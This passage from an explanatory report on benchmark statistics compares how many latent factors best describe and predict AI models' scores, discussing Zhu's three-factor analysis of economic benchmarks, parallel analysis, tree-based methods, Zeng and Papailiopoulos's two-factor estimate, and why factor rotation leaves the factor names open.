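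The average predicted 77% of the variance in the economic benchmarks, and the three factors raised this to 81%. They reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The reduction was 0.021 with two factors, 0.058 with four and 0.059 with five. For the eight other benchmarks, the three factors reduced the error slightly more, by 0.048. The result is therefore evidence that the whole set has more than one dimension, but it does not show that economic benchmarks measure something special.

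The two tests give different results because they set very different standards for an extra dimension. With 96 rows and twelve columns, the second eigenvalue had to exceed 1.57 to pass parallel analysis, and it was 0.91. But the first eigenvalue was 9.53 out of a total of 12, which left 2.47 for the other eleven. The second would have needed 64% of that remainder to pass, and it had 37%, about four times an equal share. Parallel analysis can easily miss a real second dimension when the first is this large. The prediction test only requires that an extra dimension reduce error by more than estimating it adds.

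The advantage of three factors over the average reversed when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, which predict by repeatedly splitting the data on one input at a time. The squared error was higher with three factors, by 0.23 for random forests and 0.18 for gradient boosting. Zhu notes that these methods were already less accurate than ridge regression and got worse when given three inputs for only 96 models.

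The choice of axes probably contributed. Zhu's predictors leave out the correlations between the factors, so each is roughly what remains of a factor after removing what the other two predict. This removes most of the general ability the factors share. The first factor's score alone predicted 11% of the variance, compared with 77% for the average. A linear regression can add the three scores back together with suitable weights, but a tree has to approximate that sum with many small steps. Giving the trees a general score and two contrasts instead would test this explanation, but Zhu did not try it.

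Zeng and Papailiopoulos also used prediction to estimate the number of factors, on a table of 84 AI models and 133 benchmarks with only 23% of its cells filled. They hid some of the known scores, predicted them using different numbers of factors, and found that the error was smallest with two. Two factors also explained more than 90% of the variance in the largest complete blocks of the table.

This count does not contradict Zhu's finding that four or five factors predict better than two. The number of dimensions that helps prediction depends on how much data is available to estimate them, and a real but small dimension may be too noisy to be useful. Zeng and Papailiopoulos had many missing scores, and the scores they had came from both developers and independent testers, who may have used different prompts and settings. They cite evidence that changing the testing software alone can shift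 a score by more than five points. They used only one setting per AI model, because predicting one row from a nearly identical row would have made the test too easy.

Rotating the factors does not change the predictions of an ordinary linear regression that uses all of them, so these comparisons can support the second of the four strengths of claim, that the scores have a certain number of dimensions. Rotation can slightly change the predictions of ridge regression if the new axes are not at right angles, and it can greatly change those of tree methods.

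For the same reason, better prediction does not support the names given to the dimensions. Zhu calls the first of the three date-adjusted factors "agentic and work-realistic". All four economic benchmarks load on it, but so does AA-Omniscience, a test of broad knowledge that penalises made-up answers, with a loading of 0.69. Another rotation could separate that test from the economic benchmarks or suggest a different name for every factor, and a linear regression on all three rotated factors would predict the held-out scores exactly as well.
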